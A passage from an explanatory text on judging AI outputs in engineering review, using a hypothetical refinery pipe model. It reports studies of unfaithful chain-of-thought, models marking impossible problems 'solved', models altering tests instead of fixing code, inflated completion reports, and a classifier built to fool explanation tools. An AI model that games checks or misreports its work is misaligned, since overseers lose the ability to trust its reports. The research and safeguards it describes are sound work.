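A simpler method changes one input at a time back to its reference value. This attributes 0.6 mm to temperature and 0.4 mm each to flow and age. Starting from the reference pipe and changing one input at a time gives 0.3 mm for age, 0.2 mm for temperature and 0.1 mm for flow. Temperature therefore matters most by the first method and age by the second, though the model and the pipe are the same. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of undoing one change while keeping the others, and the second measures the effect of making one change alone. A screen that shows only "main factor: temperature" omits which method was used.

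The reference pipe matters as much as the method. If the developer had chosen one that was just as hot, temperature would have received a share of zero. Mixtures can also be unrealistic. If all the refinery's hot pipes are old, the mixture of high temperature and low age describes a pipe that does not exist. The model's estimate for it is an extrapolation, but it still goes into the average. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial mixtures, so two popular attribution methods failed to reveal the discrimination.

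An attribution also describes the model, not the pipe. The 0.40 mm for temperature does not mean that cooling the pipe would have saved 0.40 mm of steel, and Siemens likewise warns that explanation tools cannot identify causal relationships in the data. In the earlier elbow example, the model estimated 8.0 mm where the wall was 4.0 mm. Shapley values would have divided that estimate exactly among the inputs without showing that it was twice the real thickness.

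These limits matter less to the developer. If temperature gets an unusually large share on most of the pipes with large errors, it is a good place to start looking, and the developer can test the suspicion by retraining the model.

### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

A heatmap is an attribution for an image. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and others rerun the model with one patch covered at a time. In quality inspection, the software can also colour the places where a product differs from faultless ones.

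Heatmaps have exposed faults in models. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. But a heatmap can look convincing and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, which mostly traced the edges of objects. A developer can repeat this check with little effort and should do so before showing an inspector a heatmap.

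A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For pipe P-2217, which the model estimated at 8.0 mm with a margin of 0.6 mm, the refinery's three-year limit set the proposed date. The date would have been earlier only if the estimate had been below 7.8 mm. Suppose the estimate would have fallen that low only if the temperature had been 205 °C instead of 180 °C. If the thermocouple is accurate to 5 °C, the engineer knows that its error could not have changed the date.

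A counterfactual explanation suits the signing engineer better than a list of each input's share in the result, because it relates to the decision and suggests something to check. Its weakness is that each decision has many counterfactuals. A faster flow might also have changed the date, and "if the pipe were five years older" is true but gives the engineer nothing to measure, so someone has to choose which inputs the software may vary.

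### The dispute over readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that engineers should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a points score, instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the reader does not know which. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful quantities. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts.

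The philosopher Alex London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London concludes that tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. Those who explain opaque models after the fact add that a partly wrong explanation can still expose a fault, as the horse pictures showed. They also argue that no known list of rules works nearly as well as a network for photographs or scanned reports. Rudin accepts that images are harder, though her group has built networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples.

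Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much less accurate a readable model is for a given task, which engineers can measure. Suppose the refinery's network has a margin of 0.6 mm and the two-constant corrosion formula has one of 0.8 mm. For a pipe that both estimate at 8.0 mm, half the remaining life is 3.5 years by the network and 3.0 years by the formula. The three-year limit makes both inspection dates the same, so the network's extra accuracy makes no difference. For a pipe estimated at 7.4 mm, the intervals are 2.0 and 1.5 years, so using the formula means inspecting six months sooner. That seems a small drawback for a model that corrosion engineers can check against known chemistry, and the refinery ought to try the formula first.

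Building the model on physical equations is a compromise. The developer can start from

thickness = original thickness − corrosion rate × years

and let a network estimate only the corrosion rate. If a ten-year-old pipe started at 9.5 mm and the network gives 0.15 mm a year, the estimate is 8.0 mm. The engineer still can't see where 0.15 came from, but can compare it with published rates for that steel, and a pipe can never grow thicker as long as the developer forbids negative rates. A looser approach adds a penalty during training whenever the network breaks the equation, which discourages impossible answers but does not rule them out.

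An equation can be readable and still be wrong if it omits relevant physics. For example, a formula with no term for the nickel and copper in the Philadelphia elbow's steel would have been wrong.

### A language model's stated reasons

The language model that extracts thickness readings from old scans can generate fluent explanations of its answers. For example, its output might attribute a reading of "8.1" to the two closed loops in the first digit, but the loops may have had nothing to do with the answer.

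*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions what influenced the answer. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

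*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models without hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both and justified each. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Such blatant contradictions were already rare in the better models of 2025. The hint experiment found omissions far more often than this study found contradictions, partly because it was designed to look for them. Omissions are also harder for a reader to notice.

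The integrator should therefore treat the model's stated reasons as suggestions to check. An enlarged image of the scanned number, shown next to the extracted reading, is a more useful explanation because an inspector can see in two seconds whether a digit is a 6 or an 8 without relying on the model's reasons.

### When explanations helped, and when they persuaded

The strongest industrial result in favour of explanations comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from the AI. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. This group found 93.0% of the defective boards, against 82.0% for the others, and took no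 longer.

Most of the benefit of heatmaps came from images the AI got right. Judging by the AI's published accuracy, these were about 195 of the 200 images. Workers with heatmaps followed the AI's correct advice 98.6% of the time, against 93.5% without, a difference of about ten images per worker. They also overruled 96.9% of its wrong outputs, against 86.4% without, but with only about 5 wrong outputs, that difference is about half an image per worker.

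Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Average accuracy, with healthy and diseased images weighted equally, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong advice less often, 50.8% of the time compared with 57.7%.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found no overall benefit from adding explanations to an AI's recommendations. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge the tone of beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions. Participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with the AI's usual explanations.

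The stable average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall.

The results differ partly because the AI outperformed people in one study but not in the other. At Siemens, the AI alone scored 95.6% on the balanced measure and workers without heatmaps scored 88.6%, so anything that made workers follow the AI more often would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so agreeing with the AI more often would improve people's scores little.

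*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. With the plainest display, people followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With the most detailed display, they followed 77.4% of correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice. They therefore handled about 62% of the advice correctly with the plain display and 67% with the detailed one. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, both figures would have been about 56%. The detailed display made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

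It also matters whether people can check the explanation. A heatmap that marks a missing component shows the worker where to look on the board, and the worker can check for the fault by comparing that spot with the picture of the faultless board. A highlighted phrase in a review supports the AI's answer but gives the reader nothing separate to check it against. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect, since Senoner and colleagues also found a gain of 6.3 percentage points among untrained people recruited online, compared with 7.7 among the factory workers.

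The signing engineer can check the last ultrasonic reading in this sense, but not a list of Shapley values. The values could even do harm by making a wrong estimate look well reasoned.

### Engineers and control-room operators

Few experiments have tested how industrial staff respond to wrong advice. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical-engineering students. In two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster than a group with on-screen procedures alone. In the hardest scenario, with a flood of alarms, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did no better on any other measure.

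*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator to compare 47 students with and without AI. Those with AI reported less workload but had lower situational awareness (a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing), although the paper's abstract says awareness increased. That is a bad combination if the AI then fails. Neither study varied the explanations or tested deliberately wrong advice.

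In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a dashboard for three manufacturing tasks. The chat assistant reduced mental workload and was faster on the less demanding tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder, and neither interface was consistently more accurate.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports a software engineering experiment with 34 participants. The fullest explanations produced the most trust but also more rejections of the AI's recommendations. The researchers had checked all the recommendations for accuracy beforehand, so the extra rejections are hardly evidence of better judgement. Because trust and rejections rose together, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting the recommendations people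 accept.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. At the refinery, approving 8.0 mm despite an inspector's note about heavy pitting would be an error of commission, while ignoring the note because no warning appeared would be an error of omission.

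Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributes both problems to attention. People with several tasks look less at whatever seems to be running well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their finding that people skip independent checks most when their mental load is high. Experts were also susceptible, and simple practice or instructions did not eliminate these problems.

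A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured how large the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 images, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave only partial protection. The percentages do not transfer to a refinery, because real errors would probably be rarer and perhaps less misleading.

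Explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from biased AI in a study that Stein (2026) describes in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. The deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stein, who writes about nuclear regulation, points out that even a reviewer with months to spare can stop checking after a year of correct outputs. The refinery's engineer faces much the same risk.

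### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs.

| | Rejected | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong outputs | 12 | 8 |
| 980 sound outputs | 49 | 931 |

The review lowers the share of errors among released outputs from 2% to 8 ÷ 939, or about 0.85%. This is useful, but it is a much weaker safeguard than "an engineer checks every output" suggests. About 80% of the rejections, 49 in total, are mistaken. If a manager complains about these and the reviewer becomes more lenient, more errors will get through.

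Sceptical reviewers can also reject sound outputs. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that, in an art task, participants who coped better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 estimates are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but rejects 5% of the sound estimates. A stricter reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but rejects 15% of the sound estimates would miss four errors instead of eight and reject 147 sound estimates instead of 49. If each rejected estimate leads to an ultrasonic measurement, the refinery would pay for 98 extra measurements on sound estimates to stop four more errors, which is probably worthwhile for a pipe full of hot hydrocarbon.

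A better model does not necessarily reduce the number of released errors. If the developer halves the error rate, 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. But if the reviewer has grown used to correct outputs and now catches only 20% of the errors, eight still get through, as many as before. Rarity alone can lower the detection rate. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

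Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two worked independently, because both see the same screen and each may assume that the other has checked. If the second reviewer independently caught 60% of the remaining eight errors, about three would get through. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had not flagged. The second reviewer should have different information, such as the inspector's photographs, and should not see the first reviewer's verdict.

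### Judging before seeing the advice

The refinery can hide the model's estimate until the engineer has entered their own. For pipe P-2217, the last reading was 8.3 mm in May 2024. At 0.2 mm a year, the wall would have lost nearly 0.6 mm by March 2027, leaving about 7.7 mm. The model's estimate of 8.0 mm therefore looks a little high, which the engineer might never have noticed if 8.0 had already been on the screen.

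Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people rated the most effective ones least favourably, so the refinery should expect complaints if it uses them.

People who record a judgement before seeing the AI's output can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, X-ray readers recorded a diagnosis before they saw any AI feedback, including a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. However, recording the early judgement lets reviewers see when a decision got worse after AI feedback. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends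 recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

The refinery's log needs another field for the engineer's first figure. Each time an inspector measures a pipe, the refinery can compare the engineer's first and final figures with the measured wall thickness. If the first figures turn out to be closer, the model is making the engineer's estimates less accurate.

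### Seeded errors and a measured catch rate

The 60% catch rate in the calculation is invented, and the refinery's real rate is unknown until someone measures it. Real errors may take years to be discovered, so it is quicker to insert known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The inspection manager could mix 60 altered estimates into the year's 3,000. If the engineer catches 36, the measured rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 47% and 72%. The engineer should know that the test exists but not which estimates were altered, and the maintenance system must delete every date based on an altered estimate before anyone can act on it. An estimate of 12.0 mm for a pipe that started at 9.5 mm would be too easy to catch. Past errors, such as an estimate that was too high for a worn elbow, make better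 tests.

There is little evidence that seeding deliberate errors works as a permanent safeguard in engineering review. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes this but offers no data. Deliberate errors work as a test: in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, misleading advice lowered performance by 17 percentage points in the art task and by 7 points in dermatology. In aviation, according to Stein, training that exposes pilots to actual automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, but does not remove it. Seeding also makes errors more common, so the measured detection rate may be somewhat higher than the reviewer's rate on an ordinary day.

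The refinery can use a measured catch rate to choose between the two workloads considered earlier: four minutes on each of 3,000 estimates, or 15 minutes on each of 800 with fallback dates for the rest. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of seeded errors at four minutes and 60% at 15. If 2% of the estimates are dangerously wrong, reviewers miss 48 of 60 errors in the fast review. In the slow review, 16 of the 800 estimates are wrong and reviewers miss about six. The model's errors on the other 2,200 pipes do no harm because the refinery uses the fallback dates, but it has to inspect those pipes earlier.

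The manager should also calculate the catch rate separately for each kind of error. An engineer might find 90% of the errors caused by mismatched pipe numbers but only 10% of the overestimates on elbows, for an overall rate of 50% if the seeded errors are evenly divided between the two kinds. The engineer's review of elbow estimates would then be too unreliable to justify leaving a pipe uninspected.

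## Accepting calculations, drawings and code produced by AI

A reviewer who misses many errors is a weak safeguard on their own. Engineers now ask general-purpose models for stress calculations, part drawings and control programs as well as estimates, and they can check some of this work in better ways than by reading it. For example, a conventional program can measure every hole in a drawing to a thousandth of a millimetre, and its accuracy does not decline over the day.

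Suppose the hypothetical refinery asks a language model to design a steel clamp to reinforce a thinning pipe. Its engineers have to decide what to accept from the model, what evidence to require, and what to do if that evidence is missing.

### One acceptance rule for each unit of work

Tan proposes dividing engineering work into units small enough for a single acceptance rule to cover each one, and assigning each unit one regime. The examples in this table are invented.

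| Regime | At the refinery | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | AI designs the clamp, and a conventional program measures it | Every accepted clamp meets the written check, if the checking program is correct | That the written check covers everything the clamp must do |
| Statistically calibrated gate | AI reads old inspection scans, and software accepts readings that score above a threshold | With stated confidence, a maximum error rate among accepted readings and a minimum share accepted | That any one reading is correct, or that the rates hold for a new model version |
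| Human judgement, AI as adviser | AI lists reasons for caution, and the signing engineer sets the date | An authorised person made the decision, and the AI's advice is labelled | That the decision is correct |
| Human judgement, AI as drafter | AI drafts a report, and the signing engineer accepts or rejects it | Nobody releases a draft without an authorised person's recorded acceptance | That the accepted draft is correct |
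| Retained conventional tool | An established program calculates the stress in the pipe | The proven tool does the work, within the range for which engineers validated it | That the calculation suits the question |
| No AI | An inspector measures the wall | Nothing made by AI enters the result | That the result is correct |

Tan does not rank the guarantees because they differ in kind. A deterministic check supports a claim about each clamp, while a statistical gate supports a claim about thousands of readings. The human regimes guarantee only that someone with authority decided, and that person may still rely too much on the AI. The statistical gate must accept a minimum share of readings, because a gate that rejected every reading would let no errors through. Like any sampling test, it cannot cover a one-off design.

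Engineers choose a regime by asking questions in a fixed order. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing useful, they keep the tool. If AI cannot help or the rules forbid it, they leave it out. If only a person may produce the result, the AI can advise. Otherwise, they use a deterministic check if they have one, a calibrated gate if they don't, and a person's acceptance if they have neither. Each unit also gets a written fallback and a list of required evidence, and the AI may not take part until all that evidence exists.

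The check used to accept an AI output must already exist. Tan applied this rule to the surviving records of an analysis from April 2026. The records described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the evidence supported only unrecorded human judgement. None of the 22 items in the audit qualified for a deterministic check or a statistical gate, and none had all the evidence it needed.

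### A clamp that passes every check

The model's clamp design passes the refinery's checking program, which confirms that the clamp is a single solid piece, that its inner diameter fits the pipe, that the steel is thick enough and that the bolt holes line up. Once installed, the clamp covers the marked point where inspectors measure the thickness of the pipe wall, so nobody can find out how fast the pipe is still thinning. The engineers needed access to that point, but they had not included this requirement in the check.

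An AI-produced design can meet its listed requirements and still have faults. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to create computer-aided designs (CAD) for 12 parts and mechanisms from text descriptions. All 12 designs met every listed requirement and 11 were valid solids, but some had gaps where pieces should have joined, or drive components with no connection to transmit motion.

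The written check may leave out part of the real requirement, or the program may carry out the check incorrectly. Engineers can test the program thoroughly and sometimes prove it correct. They can rarely prove that a written check captures a requirement stated in ordinary language, and a manager's approval does not prove it either. Tan adds that dividing the work between the program and a reviewer can make this worse. If the reviewer looks only at what the program does not measure, neither checks a requirement that is missing from both the program and the reviewer's instructions.

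This gap affects whether using AI is an improvement. Tan compares a gated process with the one it replaces, assuming that engineers handle the rejected cases as well as they would have without AI:

increase in the share of fit designs ≥ a × (h − e − g)

Here a is the share of AI designs that the gate accepts, and h is the share of those jobs on which engineers working without AI would have produced an unfit design. Among the accepted AI designs, e is the share that fails the written check and g is the share that passes it but is unfit. If the check is deterministic and correct, e is zero and the two sides are equal.

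Suppose a contractor needs 1,000 clamps, the check accepts 800 AI designs, and 2% of those (16) are unfit in ways that the written requirements don't cover. If engineers would have got 5% of the same 800 wrong (40), the AI process produces 24 fewer unfit clamps. But if the accepted designs are mostly easy ones, engineers might have got only 1% wrong (eight), and the AI process produces eight more. The engineers' average error rate over all 1,000 clamps would not show which of these is the case.

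### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The part is 2.4 metres long and made of aluminium, with four holes and three stiffeners. The analysis had 17 units. One used a deterministic check, six used established tools, four used AI drafts that Tan accepted or rejected, and six used Tan's own judgement with AI advice.

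In the unit with the deterministic check, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a CAD program that generates the beam's geometry. Claude had no access to the checking program or to a reference design. The checking program ran the code, reloaded the resulting file and made 23 checks, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm on positions and hole radii. The geometry passed all 23 on the first attempt. One success is very weak evidence of how often Claude would succeed again, so the case for accepting the geometry depends on the checking program. Before the study, that program had rejected all 15 deliberately altered versions of an approved design, including one with a hole moved by 1 mm.

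Established software then calculated the stresses by the finite-element method, which divides the beam into a mesh of small elements. If a calculated stress changes a lot when the elements get smaller, engineers cannot yet rely on it. Tan therefore set a rule before the run that a stress could pass only if it changed by at most 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

In the flanges, the wide strips along the top and bottom of the beam, the stress used for the test rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals with the finer mesh, a change of 25.9% of the fine-mesh value. The higher figure was only about half the permitted 469 megapascals, but nobody knew how much further it would rise with a still finer mesh. The software therefore withheld a pass on all four stress criteria, and the question went to the engineer. The buckling result passed. The beam could carry 4.8 times the reference load before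 buckling, against a required 1.5, and that figure changed by only about 0.1% between meshes.

The stress result also showed that the written check did not fully match the requirement. The rule excluded the area near the beam's fixed end, where stresses were likely to keep rising with a finer mesh. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, in a corner where the load enters, which the rule did not exclude. A later calculation for the middle of the flanges changed by only 0.2%, so the flanges would probably have passed if the rule had excluded that corner too. Tan reported the calculation but did not change the rule or the verdict. This was the right decision, because engineers who can adjust a rule after seeing the result can make almost any result pass.

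The study is a single case, run once. Its author designed it, approved the criteria and judged the unresolved results. He or she makes no claims about certification, structural safety or time saved. The study shows that a team could work this way, but other people would need to compare the method with ordinary practice to show that it improves decisions.

### When every tool reports success

In the spar study, conventional software passed the geometry from one step to the next. Companies are starting to let AI agents, models that operate software over many steps, do this instead. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks using the example of a battery cold plate, a metal plate with channels for coolant.

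The agent has to replace eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide, with twelve of 1.6 mm. The plate must not exceed 40 °C at a flow of 8 or 9 litres a minute, and its pressure drop must not exceed 45 kPa at the lower flow or 60 kPa at the higher. A simplified calculation puts the new design within all these limits: 39.44 °C and 40.44 kPa at 8 litres a minute, and 39.04 °C and 50.07 kPa at 9. These figures illustrate the problem and do not describe a tested product.

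Every program involved can report success while the change is still wrong:

- The CAD program saves the file, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide.
- The flow calculation finishes normally, but it used the mesh of the old plate.
- The agent leaves pressure out of its plan, so no pressure test can fail.
- Two reports agree because both used the same faulty mesh.
- Another task changes the official design after the agent's checks but before its update.

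Wang and colleagues therefore treat a tool's success message as evidence only that the tool ran. Separate checks must measure the channels in the saved file, confirm that the mesh and the calculation came from that file, and look up the official version again just before the update. Hashes make the second check easy. The refinery needs similar checks on a smaller scale. If an agent changes an inspection date, separate software should read the date back from the maintenance system.

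The prototype made none of the hazardous updates in 29 test cases. Wang and colleagues warn that this result measures agreement with a fixed set of cases, not a safety probability. Even 29 random trials without a failure could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Their own software also had the fault they describe. One component reported a match although the system already held evidence of a mismatch, and an audit used the same misinterpretation of a parameter as the work it checked.

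### How often the work is wrong

The best models of 2026 usually get demanding engineering code right, but not consistently. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 finite-element programming tasks, five times each. Without running its code, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in 87.1% of attempts, while the weakest model managed 32.9%. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. An engineer benefits from the higher figure only if they can tell which program is correct.

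Control code that runs may still do the wrong thing. Factory controllers read the sensors, run the program and set the outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written programs with a reference after every cycle. Across eight models, some fairly old, 84.93% of programs compiled and 74.63% behaved correctly. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 84.39%. For 157 of the faulty programs, the researchers also tried checking only the final outputs, which missed 98 of them. In one case the outputs were wrong for two cycles until a reset hid the error, which on a press could be long enough to injure someone.

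CAD results depend heavily on how researchers score them. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), the best system averaged 61.03% overall and 84.66% when rebuilding parts from drawings. Those averages give credit for partly correct geometry, so they are not the share of usable parts. In *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks from factory automation, the CAD programs written by six large models ran between 57% and 81% of the time. The overlap between the solids they produced and the intended ones ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Both teams work for companies, gNucleus AI and JD Industrial.

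A model with the correct shape may also be hard to change later. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rebuild 11 existing models in editable form, five of the rebuilt models contained invalid solids, and only four passed all ten test edits. In one model, making a housing deeper closed up its holes.

Engineering calculations can also go wrong because the question itself is wrong. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and one with a contradiction, such as a gauge showing that the end of a beam had moved down when the loads must have lifted it. Models could answer "cannot solve", but the instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed. Three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems.

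Three other recent models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of these, the model pointed out the contradiction, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". Software that read only the status would have recorded 11 successes. In a later test of four models, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for an explanation. Three of the four then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. The refinery should therefore test its own instructions on both impossible and valid problems.

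A calculation can also have correct arithmetic but use the wrong method. In *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), the most common error in heat-shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles was choosing the wrong formula, which made up about 18% of the errors the graders labelled. That share is rough because many of the grading responses were cut off.

Suppose the refinery's language model calculates the remaining life of a 15-year-old pipe that has thinned from 9.5 to 8.0 mm. It uses the average corrosion rate since the pipe was new, 0.1 mm a year, although recent readings show 0.2 mm, so it gets 20 years instead of 10. The refinery allows at most three years between inspections, so an inspector would still check the pipe in time, but someone might already have cancelled the order for replacement pipe.

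### When one model checks another

A model's report that its work is finished is poor evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak reports a coding model that submitted work in every trial, while an external check passed only 44%. Letting a model test its work helps, but the tests can contain the same mistake as the work. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which a model could test its code and still submitted a wrong program. In 28.5% of them, the tests and the code shared an error. Kimi K3, for example, applied a material property incorrectly and made the same error when calculating the results its tests expected. In 12%, the model changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, instead of correcting the code. The most common fault, found in 73.1%, was that the tests left out relevant conditions, such as anything other than a perfect cube. AI judges classified these faults, so their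 percentages are approximate.

Hamdi and colleagues got better results when GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it from the specification, without seeing the source. The chance that three attempts were all correct was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each worked alone without running any code. Part of the gain may come from the extra computing and the chance to revise. Fable still approved six wrong programs out of 85, and with the roles reversed Astra approved ten.

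Writing the tests separately from the code also helps when a single model writes both. In their study of controllers, Chen and colleagues had each model write its tests in a separate session before it wrote any code. The software then repaired programs that did not compile and used the tests to choose among five candidates. The share of correct programs rose from 74.63% to 83.31%. They acknowledge that the model can still misread the specification in the same way in both sessions.

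A second model used to check the first may still make the same mistakes, even if it comes from another company. Kim and colleagues, cited by Tan, studied more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A second model can therefore miss more of the first one's errors than testing each model separately would suggest.

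Engineers can still use agreement between models as part of a statistical gate once they have measured how often the models agree on a wrong answer in the same kind of work. No such measurement exists for a one-off clamp, so the expected answer has to come from a source other than a language model, such as a hand calculation, a textbook case with a known solution or a load test on the finished clamp.

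### Why qualifying the model is difficult

Aviation had standards for software that produces or checks engineering work long before language models existed. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published DO-330 on qualifying software tools in 2011. Engineers have to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. As Tan explains, the required level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and on how critical that software is. A program that generates code for flight controls can put an error into the aircraft, so qualifying it takes far more evidence than qualifying one that can only fail to detect an error.

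To qualify a tool, engineers write down what it must do and show that a particular version does it in the environment where they will use it. At the stricter levels they also need evidence of how its developer built it. This works for a conventional code generator because someone can specify which code each symbol in a diagram should produce.

A general-purpose language model is difficult to assure. Nobody can write a complete specification of the correct response to "design a clamp for this pipe", and suppliers seldom disclose their training data and development records. If a supplier updated a hosted model without notice, the evidence gathered on the earlier version would also be out of date. A frozen open-weight model avoids that problem, but a refinery using one would still have no complete specification to test it against.

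DO-330 allows a practical alternative, since a tool needs no qualification if something else verifies its output. The refinery can treat the language model's drafts as untrusted and put its effort into the program that measures the clamps. That program is short, its specification fits on a page, and it changes only when the refinery changes it. The wing-spar study used a checker of this kind, though it had been tested and code-reviewed rather than formally qualified.

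If the supplier then replaces the language model, the checking program will still measure the same things equally well. But the new model's clamps may be unfit in new ways, which a check written for the old clamps could miss. The signing engineer should therefore examine the first clamps from each new version of the model in full, including everything the program has already measured.

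## Keeping the evidence valid after drift, updates and incidents

A new version of a model is an obvious reason to test again. Test results can also expire while the model stays exactly the same, because they describe how it performed with particular pipes, sensors and people. The invented refinery's piping model can lose its evidence in at least six ways:

| What changes | At the refinery | Evidence that may no longer hold |
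|---|---|---|
| The plant | Engineers raise the flow through a unit from 2 to 3 m/s | The error margin for that unit |
| Sensors | An ageing thermocouple reads 10 °C too low | Tests that used accurate temperatures |
| Feedstock | The refinery buys a more corrosive crude oil | The error rate and the margin |
| People | After a year of good estimates, the signing engineer stops looking at old readings | The measured catch rate |
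| The software | The developer releases version 3.3 | Tests of version 3.2 |
| The data | Inspectors seldom measure pipes that the model calls safe | The error rate calculated from inspections |

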